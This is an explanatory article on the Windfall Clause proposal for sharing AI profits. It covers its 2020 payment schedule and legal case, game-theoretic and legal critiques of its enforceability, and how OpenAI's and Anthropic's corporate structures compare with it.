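# The Windfall Clause after 2020: criticism, company structures and plans to share AI wealth

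## What the 2020 report proposed and what its lead author wrote next

The Windfall Clause is a proposal for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) may create. A company that signs it makes a binding promise, before it is very rich, to donate a set share of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The proposal comes from the field of AI governance, which studies how laws, institutions and contracts can shape the development of AI. It responds to the worry that AI could come to do much of the work people now do for pay, and that the income from this work could go to the shareholders of a few firms in a few countries.

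The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at the University of Oxford, liked the idea but set it aside for a while because it was unclear whether company directors, who manage other people's money, could legally promise so much of it to charity. Cullen O'Keefe took up the question as an intern there in the summer of 2018, and later told the story on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

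The legal research grew into a full report, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which set out the promise, a schedule of payments, a case for the promise's legality and some ways to spend the money. O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe wrote it for the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. O'Keefe had taken a job in policy research at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and gave a contact address there. OpenAI also helped to pay for the work, so one of the sponsors was an obvious candidate to sign the clause. The six authors put the idea forward tentatively, and were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

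### An early promise on a sliding scale

In a shorter conference paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) explain that they want the promise in force before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits. Signing at that stage costs little because each firm will probably never have to pay. A firm that already expects such profits has far more reason to refuse.

The windfall function is a schedule that sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income taxes and measure it as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that the schedule stays meaningful if AI makes the whole economy much larger. Roughly, profits count as a windfall if they are at least 1% of gross world product. The table gives the 2020 report's illustrative rates. The dollar amounts, added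 here, assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, a rounded present-day figure.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | The same in dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. A firm whose profit equals 2% of gross world product pays nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9 percentage points and 20% on the last point. That comes to 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profit.

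If the AI chipmaker Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in each quarter of a year, its annual profit would be about $261 billion, or 0.22% of gross world product. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% on the remaining $141 billion. The payment would be about $1.4 billion, or half a percent of the year's earnings. The Windfall Clause counts profit before income taxes, so a calculation based on after-tax net income would understate what a company owes.

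In 2020 the authors could place only one firm, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, above the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology firm of 2018, had earned about 0.06% of gross world product. With the profit assumed here, Nvidia would owe small payments. Its profit would have to grow about 4.6-fold before the 20% rate applied to any of it. Until then, the Clause would require no more than about 1% of profit, the share that a typical large American company already gives to charity.

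The schedule also treats each firm separately. One company with a profit of $5 trillion would owe about $771 billion, while five companies with $1 trillion each would owe $44 billion in total. O'Keefe conceded on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the gains might be spread over so many firms that none reached a windfall, even though the industry as a whole did. He thought a modified clause might cover this case. As it stands, the Clause could yield little even if AI profits were very large and belonged to a small group of shareholders.

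The small payments in the second bracket would give the firm practice and give the recipients a reason to organise while the stakes are low. They would also help in court, since a firm that has paid for years can hardly argue that it never meant the promise seriously. The authors also wanted total payments to rise smoothly, so that a firm always keeps more when it earns more and is never tempted to stop at a particular profit level.

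O'Keefe was not strongly attached to these rates, and by the time of the podcast he leaned towards using market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, as the trigger instead of profit. A firm can shrink its reported profit by spending more, but it has little reason to push down its own share price. However, a firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### The legal argument

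Directors of an American company owe its shareholders fiduciary duties, legal duties to manage the company for its benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, the legal home of more major American corporations than any other state. Courts there apply the business judgment rule, which means they defer to decisions made in good faith by informed directors with no conflicts of interest. Judges have extended the rule to charitable gifts, on the theory that giving earns a company goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate donation.

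Delaware courts require that a corporate gift be reasonable in size, guided by the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, which the authors give as 10% of taxable income. A large payment under the Clause could far exceed that. The authors reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and they compare it with stock options. In 2005, soon after investors had valued Facebook at $100 million, the company granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The options eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that does not make the original grant excessive.

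They also estimated the expected cost of the promise. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, those payments cost about $649 million at signing. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year (all figures are in 2010 dollars).

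The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting, while the more usual division by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion. The length of the wait matters far more. With the 0.9 multiplier and everything else unchanged, shortening the wait from forty-one years to ten raises the cost to about $17 billion. The legal case is therefore strongest for the firms least likely to pay. O’Keefe accepted this on the podcast, saying “the clock is ticking” because a company very close to the goal probably could not justify signing to its shareholders.

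Once a firm has signed, the law would make it hard for shareholders to undo the promise. The authors think shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge it, and that a Delaware court would be reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent recipient. The authors are more cautious about China, since none of them is an expert in its law, but they note that its company law encourages some corporate giving.

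### Why a firm might sign, and where the money would go

The report's case for signing draws on the general case for corporate charity. Signing might win a firm goodwill from customers and help it recruit scarce AI researchers. On recruitment, the report cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Signing might also reduce political risk, because a government has less cause to seize or heavily tax a firm that has already promised to share. The report's most unusual precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to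 the size of the profits.

These benefits would begin at signing, long before any payments. The argument is reasonable, but its evidence comes from ordinary corporate giving, not from any AI firm's response to this promise. O'Keefe suspected that the attitudes of managers and employees would decide the matter. In the forum post that announced the report, *FHI Report* (2020), O'Keefe responded to criticism about its effect on investment and planned further discussions with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with industry members.

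The authors don't offer a full plan for distributing the money. The firm would pay a “distributor”, which would also be the counterparty to the firm's promise and could sue if the firm failed to pay. A good distributor, in their view, would spend effectively, answer for its decisions, seem legitimate to the people it serves and be acceptable to the firms. An appendix sketches an expert-run grant fund, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund for AI projects that serve the United Nations’ development goals.

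### What the authors left open

The unresolved questions are scattered through the report, and later work has had to take them up. The main ones are these:

- Should profit, market value or something else trigger payment, and should a firm pay in cash or in shares?
- If a government taxes the windfall, which taxes should replace the firm’s obligation, and who would judge?
- Can careful drafting prevent evasion, and could any court enforce the contract against one of the most powerful organisations in the world?
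- Would investors move their money to firms that had not signed? If perverse incentives proved unavoidable, the authors conceded, the project might not be worth pursuing.
- Should the money do the most good possible, or compensate people whom AI has harmed? Should it go out per person, per country or according to need?
- How could everyone have a say in spending it?
- Who should control advanced AI? The authors largely set this aside and dealt only with who should benefit from it.

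### The “AI Benefits” posts and later work

O’Keefe (2020) next wrote about how to spend the windfall, in five posts on “AI Benefits” published on a personal blog, *Jural Networks*, between 22 June and 21 July 2020. O’Keefe also copied the posts to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively.

The first post, *Introducing “AI Benefits”*, defines the term as AI applications that are good for humanity, then narrows the subject to benefits that markets would not supply by default. A business may neglect a useful product because it cannot charge everyone who gains, as with AI work on climate change, or because the people who would gain most are poor. A profit-making company can still provide such a benefit, because O’Keefe's criterion is the motive for providing it.

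In *AI Benefits Post 2*, O'Keefe makes human wellbeing the first goal and adds equality, autonomy, democratic decision-making and caution about predicting effects on complex systems, but admits to having no good method for trading these goals off against each other. O'Keefe also distinguishes benefits from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or as morality requires. A system can do exactly what its owner wants without benefiting anyone else.

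In the later posts, O’Keefe mostly posed questions and asked for expert help. *AI Benefits Post 4* covers when a company should apply its AI to a problem and when it should give money instead, whether it should prefer proven programmes to uncertain ones, and whether it should give now or invest and give later. The fullest discussion is about geography. Global goods, such as knowledge of how to make a new vaccine, can spread across the world at little extra cost, while national programmes fit local needs better but take a lot of work to run. O’Keefe favoured spending small sums on global goods and dividing very large sums among countries in proportion to population, but did not specify the threshold between them.

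Split equally among eight billion people, the $1.4 billion in the Nvidia example would come to about 18 cents each. Under the Clause, a firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe about $251 billion, or $31 a person. Even that larger sum might do more good if spent on vaccines or other shared goods than if divided into equal cash payments.

The last post, *AI Benefits Post 5*, is about who should decide how to share the benefits. O'Keefe expected most companies to lack the necessary expertise and to need a group of specialists, whose role could range from advice to full control. An outside group would be less likely to put the firm's interests first. Democratic control is harder because no worldwide electorate exists, votes at the United Nations do not follow population, and a company's home government would spend most of the money at home. O'Keefe considered online polls and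 randomly selected focus groups, but asked whether a private company could legitimately build its own democracy.

O'Keefe has since moved into broader questions of AI law. He was research director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent legal research organisation, by July 2024, when Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) discussed a plan for governing the AI supply chain in *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*. One of LawAI's main projects is law-following AI, meaning systems designed to refuse illegal actions. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its Legal Frontiers team introduced the idea in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025 and planned to expand its work on automated governance in 2026. On the 2020 podcast, O'Keefe had voiced a related fear that a company with very powerful AI might use it to sway court cases or to hide how it was evading the Clause.

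## Whether firms would sign, and whether the promise would hold

The 2020 report's case for signing rested on goodwill, recruitment and political risk. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give a different reason. They argue that if every competitor signs, each has less to gain from cutting corners on safety, and all of them can be better off because a disaster becomes less likely.

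### A race in which safety costs speed

Their argument extends a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, firms compete to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly. Each firm has a capability, which is its speed before it takes any precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

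If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", a measure of how much a firm minds a rival's victory. When *e* is 0, losing is as good as winning, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms, enmity is 0.5, and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can win by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, for an expected payoff of about *s* − 0.2. If the rival accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.5*s*. The rival does better by undercutting whenever *s* is above 0.4, so the leader cannot go above 0.4 without losing the race. At that safety level, the chance of disaster is 60%.

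A Windfall Clause adds two numbers to the model. The first is the share of the prize that the winner must donate. The second is "donation enmity", which measures how much less a firm values a donated dollar than a dollar it wins. At a donation enmity of 0.25, a firm values a donated dollar at 75 cents, whichever firm donates it.

If the firms pledge half the prize, winning is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.875. Losing is worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.625. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and the rival now undercuts only if the leader's safety level is above 0.7. The table shows the same calculation for other pledges.

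| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One tenth | 43% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Half | 70% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Two thirds | 100% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both firms gain from every pledge in the table. The leader gains most by pledging two thirds, the smallest pledge that removes the danger. Under the 2020 report's illustrative rates, a firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe only about a tenth of those profits. In this example, a pledge of that size cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 57%. The large safety benefits require a much larger pledge than the one O'Keefe's group sketched.

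### Three findings and their assumptions

Bova and colleagues report that firms benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions. Their main case has two firms and an enmity of 0.5, with each firm's capability drawn at random between 0 and 2. The firms decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead. Without a Clause, the average risk of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk, so a firm benefits from signing if it values the donations at 58% or more of the prize.

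They also find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, their formulas give a 45% risk of disaster, and signing is worthwhile even if a firm values the donations at only 33% of the prize. Such a firm would rather a rival won and kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes, but it signs anyway because the race is so dangerous. Greater enmity between the firms and closer capabilities have a similar effect.

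Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to leave the Clause once they learn each other's capabilities, which is their most important result for enforcement. They also show that there is always some version of the Clause that the leader prefers to none, if the leader would otherwise run some risk of disaster and values donations at half the prize or more. They conclude that an early promise is credible.

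The model's numbers give some reason to doubt this. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead in the main case can choose full safety without the Clause, so a pledge only costs it money. Two random draws between 0 and 2 are at least that far apart 56% of the time. If the firms have pledged everything and value donations at 75% of the prize, the leader, which is the firm most likely to owe the money, would prefer to cancel the Clause in about 66% of cases.

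The findings also depend on the assumptions that the race happens once and has a single winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that the firms trust the winner to pay. Another assumption is that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no firm can stay out while its rivals bear the cost.

Later work supports the idea that competition for the prize drives much of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule. Assuming that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken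 from a scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes between about 40% and over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making each laboratory count the full danger it creates, and the average is 65%.

Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Gan does not model a Windfall Clause, but the finding is consistent with the requirement that every competitor sign.

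### Does the Clause shrink the prize or enlarge it?

Bova and colleagues also assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. Larks (2023) disputes a version of this assumption in a March forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. Larks argues that the firm's managers would in practice decide where the money went, so profits that would have gone to a broad group of investors, including pension funds, would instead fund the chief executive's causes. Larks thinks someone with strong political interests would value such a fund roughly as much as personal wealth.

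Ben West, a commenter, illustrated the argument with numbers, and Larks accepted the summary. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company is entitled to 10% of its profits. If the company must donate half its profits, the executive's own share falls to 5%, but the executive now directs another 50%. On these figures, winning becomes more attractive if the executive values a charitable dollar at more than ten cents of personal money. Many rival executives hold shares across the market, so they would gain a little from another firm's success, and the donation would reduce that gain.

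The 2021 model gives the same result under a different assumption about who benefits from the donations. If control over the donations doubles the value of winning and leaves the value of losing unchanged, the leader's safety level in the two-firm example above falls from 0.4 to about 0.27.

Commenters offered several replies:

- One pointed out that the 2020 report's sample arrangements all pay a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that the target was the Clause as firms would probably implement it. Larks knew of no firm that had set up such a trust, and expected management to have great influence over its design.
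- Another suggested that shareholders could direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve executives' incentives, but thought it would remove much of the point. Shareholders who already give to charity could simply give less elsewhere.
- A third asked about supervision by the board. Larks expected a board to block gross abuses and otherwise defer, especially at technology companies whose founders hold extra votes.

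Whether the objection holds depends on who controls the money after the firm has paid. If an independent recipient controls it, and the firms chose that recipient before the race was decided, West's calculation no longer applies because the executive has no say in how the money is used. Larks largely accepts this and proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance. The objection is therefore strong against a promise to give to good causes of the firm's choosing, but weak against the structure described in the 2020 report. It does mean that firms must choose the recipient before the money arrives.

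Independence isn't enough, because the losing firms must also value what the recipient does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Even an enormous potential harm therefore doesn't slow the race. Sharing the prize does slow it, and Tan names windfall clauses as a way to share it. However, the share in Tan's equations goes to the losing player, and the equations imply that it must approach one half as the expected harm from a catastrophe grows. A donation to malaria research would have the same effect only if the loser cared about malaria research nearly as much as about its own income.

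Larks also noticed a smaller drafting problem. The Clause counts profit before tax, while American law limits how much of a donation a company can deduct. If a government taxed profits at 60% and capped the deduction at 10% of profits, a firm in the Clause's 50% bracket would owe $104 in tax and donations on each extra $100 it earned. Larks suggests counting profit after tax instead.

### Selling the windfall before it arrives

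A firm might be able to avoid paying without openly refusing. John Bridge, then a law student, studied how firms could do this in a series of forum posts that opened with *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*. Bridge planned to cover England, India, Israel, Canada, Singapore, the British Virgin Islands and Ireland, published a long analysis of English law, and shelved the project in 2023.

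Will Greenman, a commenter, described the most troubling way to avoid the Clause. Suppose one unit of company A has a 30% chance of soon producing a windfall, and few people know it. A large shareholder pushes A to sell the unit to company B, which has not signed a Clause. B pays with its own shares, which A passes on to its shareholders. If the unit succeeds, B earns the profit, A's shareholders benefit through their new shares, and A owes nothing.

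Bridge developed the example in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. The counterparty could argue that A had acted in bad faith, but to enforce the promise in court it would have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale, that this was enough to trigger the Clause, that A broke its obligations deliberately or negligently, and that B bought in bad faith. The best evidence would be in A's private records, and careful executives could keep their most important conversations out of them.

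English law offers some protection. Courts will disregard a sham company that exists only to avoid an obligation, and the contract can require every company in a corporate group to sign. A court can also unwind a sale that cheats creditors, but only if the seller received far less than the unit was worth. The counterparty would again have to prove the unit's value, and the law protects later buyers who acted honestly.

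According to the 2020 report, a firm would probably not sell its most valuable technology. Bridge thought a sale was more likely, because companies discount future income, and a patient buyer, such as a national government, might offer a very large sum up front.

Greenman also asked whether a company could buy assets from its own shareholders at inflated prices, so that the profit never appeared. Bridge replied that shareholders were unlikely to own assets worth 0.1% of the world economy, so a purchase on that scale would obviously be in bad faith. Selling a promising unit is harder to stop because it can look like ordinary business.

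### What a court could order

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When a loss depends on future events, an English court estimates the chance that they would have happened. If it found a 30% chance of $100 billion in windfall payments, it could in principle award $30 billion. But it would award nothing if it considered the windfall "remote speculation", and Bridge feared that judges would take this view until the profits arrived.

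The problem is much smaller when a firm has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, because the counterparty can cite the firm's accounts. In answer to Greenman, Bridge noted that damages under English law cover losses that both sides had in mind when they signed, and that a huge payment is the whole purpose of this contract. The problem is harder when the firm acts before the profits appear.

In those cases the two halves of the legal argument conflict. Directors can justify the promise to shareholders because a windfall is very unlikely at signing, but a counterparty that sues must show that a windfall was likely enough to be worth a great deal of money. The conflict may disappear if a windfall becomes more likely between signing and breach, but the firm's lawyers would surely quote its own early estimates.

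Weak damages encourage what lawyers call efficient breach, where breaking a contract costs less than keeping it. Suppose a firm expects to owe $10 billion, would spend $100 million on a lawsuit, and sees a 40% chance of having to pay in full. Breach has an expected cost of $4.1 billion, compared with $10 billion for keeping the contract, so a firm that cared only about money would break it. Bridge acknowledged that this reasoning leaves out reputation, political risk and the consciences of managers and staff. The 2020 report gave these as reasons for firms to sign, and much of the enforcement would have to come from them too.

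A court can instead order the firm to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English judges grant it at their discretion, usually when money cannot replace the thing promised, so they are unlikely to grant it for a promise to pay money. They also refuse the order if the other party gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an honest third party. Selling a unit to an innocent buyer could therefore rule out the strongest remedy.

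Bridge's most promising suggestion is a Clause that pays in shares of a special class. English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to deliver them. But creating such shares normally requires 75% of the shareholders' votes. That requirement would not obstruct Google DeepMind, the London AI company, because Alphabet owns all of it.

The parties could also try to settle the amount in advance. Greenman suggested a fixed sum payable on breach. Bridge thought this would probably fail, because English courts strike out terms that punish a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Bridge also considered a statement in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the firm could not later claim otherwise. A binding valuation by a panel of experts would avoid sceptical judges, but the firm would press for sceptical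 experts, and it would always know more about its own technology than the panel did.

### How much depends on the country

Some of these difficulties are specific to England. American law reads a duty of good faith into business contracts, while English judges seldom do so and tend to interpret even an explicit duty narrowly. In the United States, the recipient of a promised gift can sometimes enforce the promise after relying on it to their detriment. In England, the parties would need a formal deed or some payment in return, and a court could order specific performance only if there had been payment. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge advised English companies to look for a more suitable foreign law, and foreign companies to avoid English law.

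English law is more favourable on directors' decisions. A court will overrule directors only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have made. Bridge saw little risk that a court would overrule a decision to sign on either ground.

If several AI companies publicly adopt the Clause and urge others to follow, a regulator might treat this as coordination that restricts competition. The agreements would then be void under competition law, and the companies could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Bridge thought this unlikely, but advised signatories not to publicise the Clause or recruit their rivals, and to consult the regulator first. This advice conflicts with the 2021 model, which needs every rival to sign, and much of the goodwill described in the 2020 report depends on publicity.

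Bridge concluded that people interested in AI policy should become much less confident in the Clause, and recommended getting a formal opinion from an experienced barrister. The analysis is a student's work on English law, not a settled account of it. But Greenman's example does not depend on English law, and any contract that measures one company's profits must account for profits that move to another company.

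### The record of signatories

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause as of early December 2026. AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, whether one would do so by 2025. The 121 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved "No" on 1 February 2025.

Leading companies do sign other joint commitments. In September 2026 five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan notes, the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

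The companies' own plans to share their wealth are the closest they have come to signing a Windfall Clause. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had resolved how its proposals would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. The separate giving pledge by Anthropic's founders is "voluntary, revocable", according to the headline of Canelakes's *Fortune* article (2026). A Windfall Clause, by contrast, would give an outside body the right to sue.

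Bova and colleagues claim only that firms gain if all of them sign together, so the lack of signatures does not refute them. It counts more against the 2020 report's simpler argument that signing costs little and brings goodwill immediately. Any firm could have acted on that argument without waiting for the others, but none is known to have done so in more than six years.

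## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures compare with the Clause

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have made other arrangements to share their wealth instead of signing a Windfall Clause. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and has attached a profit-making business to it in two ways. Anthropic has let outside trustees choose most of its directors and has set aside shares for public benefit. The table compares these arrangements with the Clause.

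| Arrangement | What triggers a payment | Who owes it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Annual profit above 0.1% of gross world product | The company | The counterparty | The company and the counterparty together |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | An investor's return passes a fixed multiple of the investment | OpenAI's for-profit arm | OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit and the investors |
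| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | A share price more than ten times higher after 15 years | OpenAI's for-profit arm, in shares | The Foundation | The Foundation and the for-profit arm |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing | Nobody | There is no payment to enforce | The trustees with the board or the stockholders, or a large majority of stockholders alone |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The board's decision, once the share price has risen by half | Anthropic, in shares | No known outside body | Anthropic's board |
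| Anthropic founders' pledges | Each founder's decision | The founder | Nobody | The founder |

### OpenAI's cap on returns

In March 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by its nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed limit, and everything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

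TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap once it generated $1 billion. If it generated $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

Above the cap, the nonprofit's share was 100%, twice the top rate in the 2020 report's windfall function. But the cap limited an investor's total return to a multiple of the sum invested, regardless of the company's size relative to the world economy. The more money OpenAI raised, the more it had to earn before the nonprofit received anything. If investors put in $100 billion with a cap of ten times that sum, they could take the first $1 trillion.

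The nonprofit was in effect the counterparty, and it also controlled the company that owed the money. OpenAI tried to limit this conflict of interest by allowing only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake and barring those directors from voting on payouts to investors. But the board, which could enforce the cap, could also agree to loosen it, and OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might revise the structure "as the world changes".

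According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it in 2021 as "single digits now", which was stricter than the original 100 times the investment. The post also cites 2023 reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times would rise to about 619 times after ten years. An investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year might then never reach its cap, and the nonprofit would get nothing from it.

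### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

OpenAI abolished the cap on 28 October 2025, when its business became OpenAI Group PBC and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. All shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, so the investor in the example would keep the full $3 billion.

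The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% was worth around $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These percentages date from the restructuring, and any shares OpenAI has issued since would have diluted them.

Whether the Foundation gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps allowed investors and employees to take $1 trillion in total. If the company generated $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would give it $130 billion. If the company generated $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount if the company generates about $1.35 trillion. The real total of the caps may have been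 quite different, but for any fixed total, the caps are better for the nonprofit once the company generates enough.

In the restructuring, the Foundation therefore gave up part of its claim on the extreme profits that the Windfall Clause is designed for, and immediately got a valuable asset. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, emphasised the immediate benefit in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

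The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year until 2040. The further the price is above the target, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but does not give an amount.

The warrant is the part of OpenAI's present structure most like a Windfall Clause. OpenAI agreed to it in advance, and it costs the other shareholders nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well. It also resembles two suggested revisions of the Clause, O'Keefe's to use market value as the trigger and Bridge's to pay in shares. However, the warrant depends on the share price at a single date. If the price rose twentyfold by 2035 and then collapsed, the Foundation might receive nothing from it.

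On paper, the Foundation is in a much stronger position than the distributor in the 2020 report, because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. But the two boards overlap. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board, though one of the seven was due to leave it within a year. If the company tried to avoid honouring the warrant, most of the people deciding whether the Foundation should sue would also be directors of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware provide some outside supervision, and OpenAI negotiated with them for nearly a year before the restructuring.

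Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued OpenAI, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable mission his donations were meant to support. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict left the 2025 structure in place without settling whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal. A Windfall Clause would at least make clear who was entitled to sue, though the counterparty would also have to sue in time.

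### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put the public interest ahead of profit in some decisions. But in an ordinary public benefit corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make its directors accountable to people other than stockholders as well. It reasoned that members of the public who bear the risks of AI cannot bargain with the company as customers and suppliers can.

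The Trust helps control the company but distributes no profit. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it owns a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that this stock carries no economic rights. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major actions. The company expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by ensuring that managers test new models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them.

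Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One place was empty when Anthropic filed its listing documents, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

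Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Under the listing documents, a company held by the seven co-founders has a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote. If they cannot agree, it is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders lose this power after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining in the company. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the Trust fills the other four, one of which needs an additional approval.

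### How strong is the Trust?

Critics have worried since Anthropic's Trust began that stockholders could override it. Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic defended these provisions as a way to fix the Trust if the experiment went wrong.

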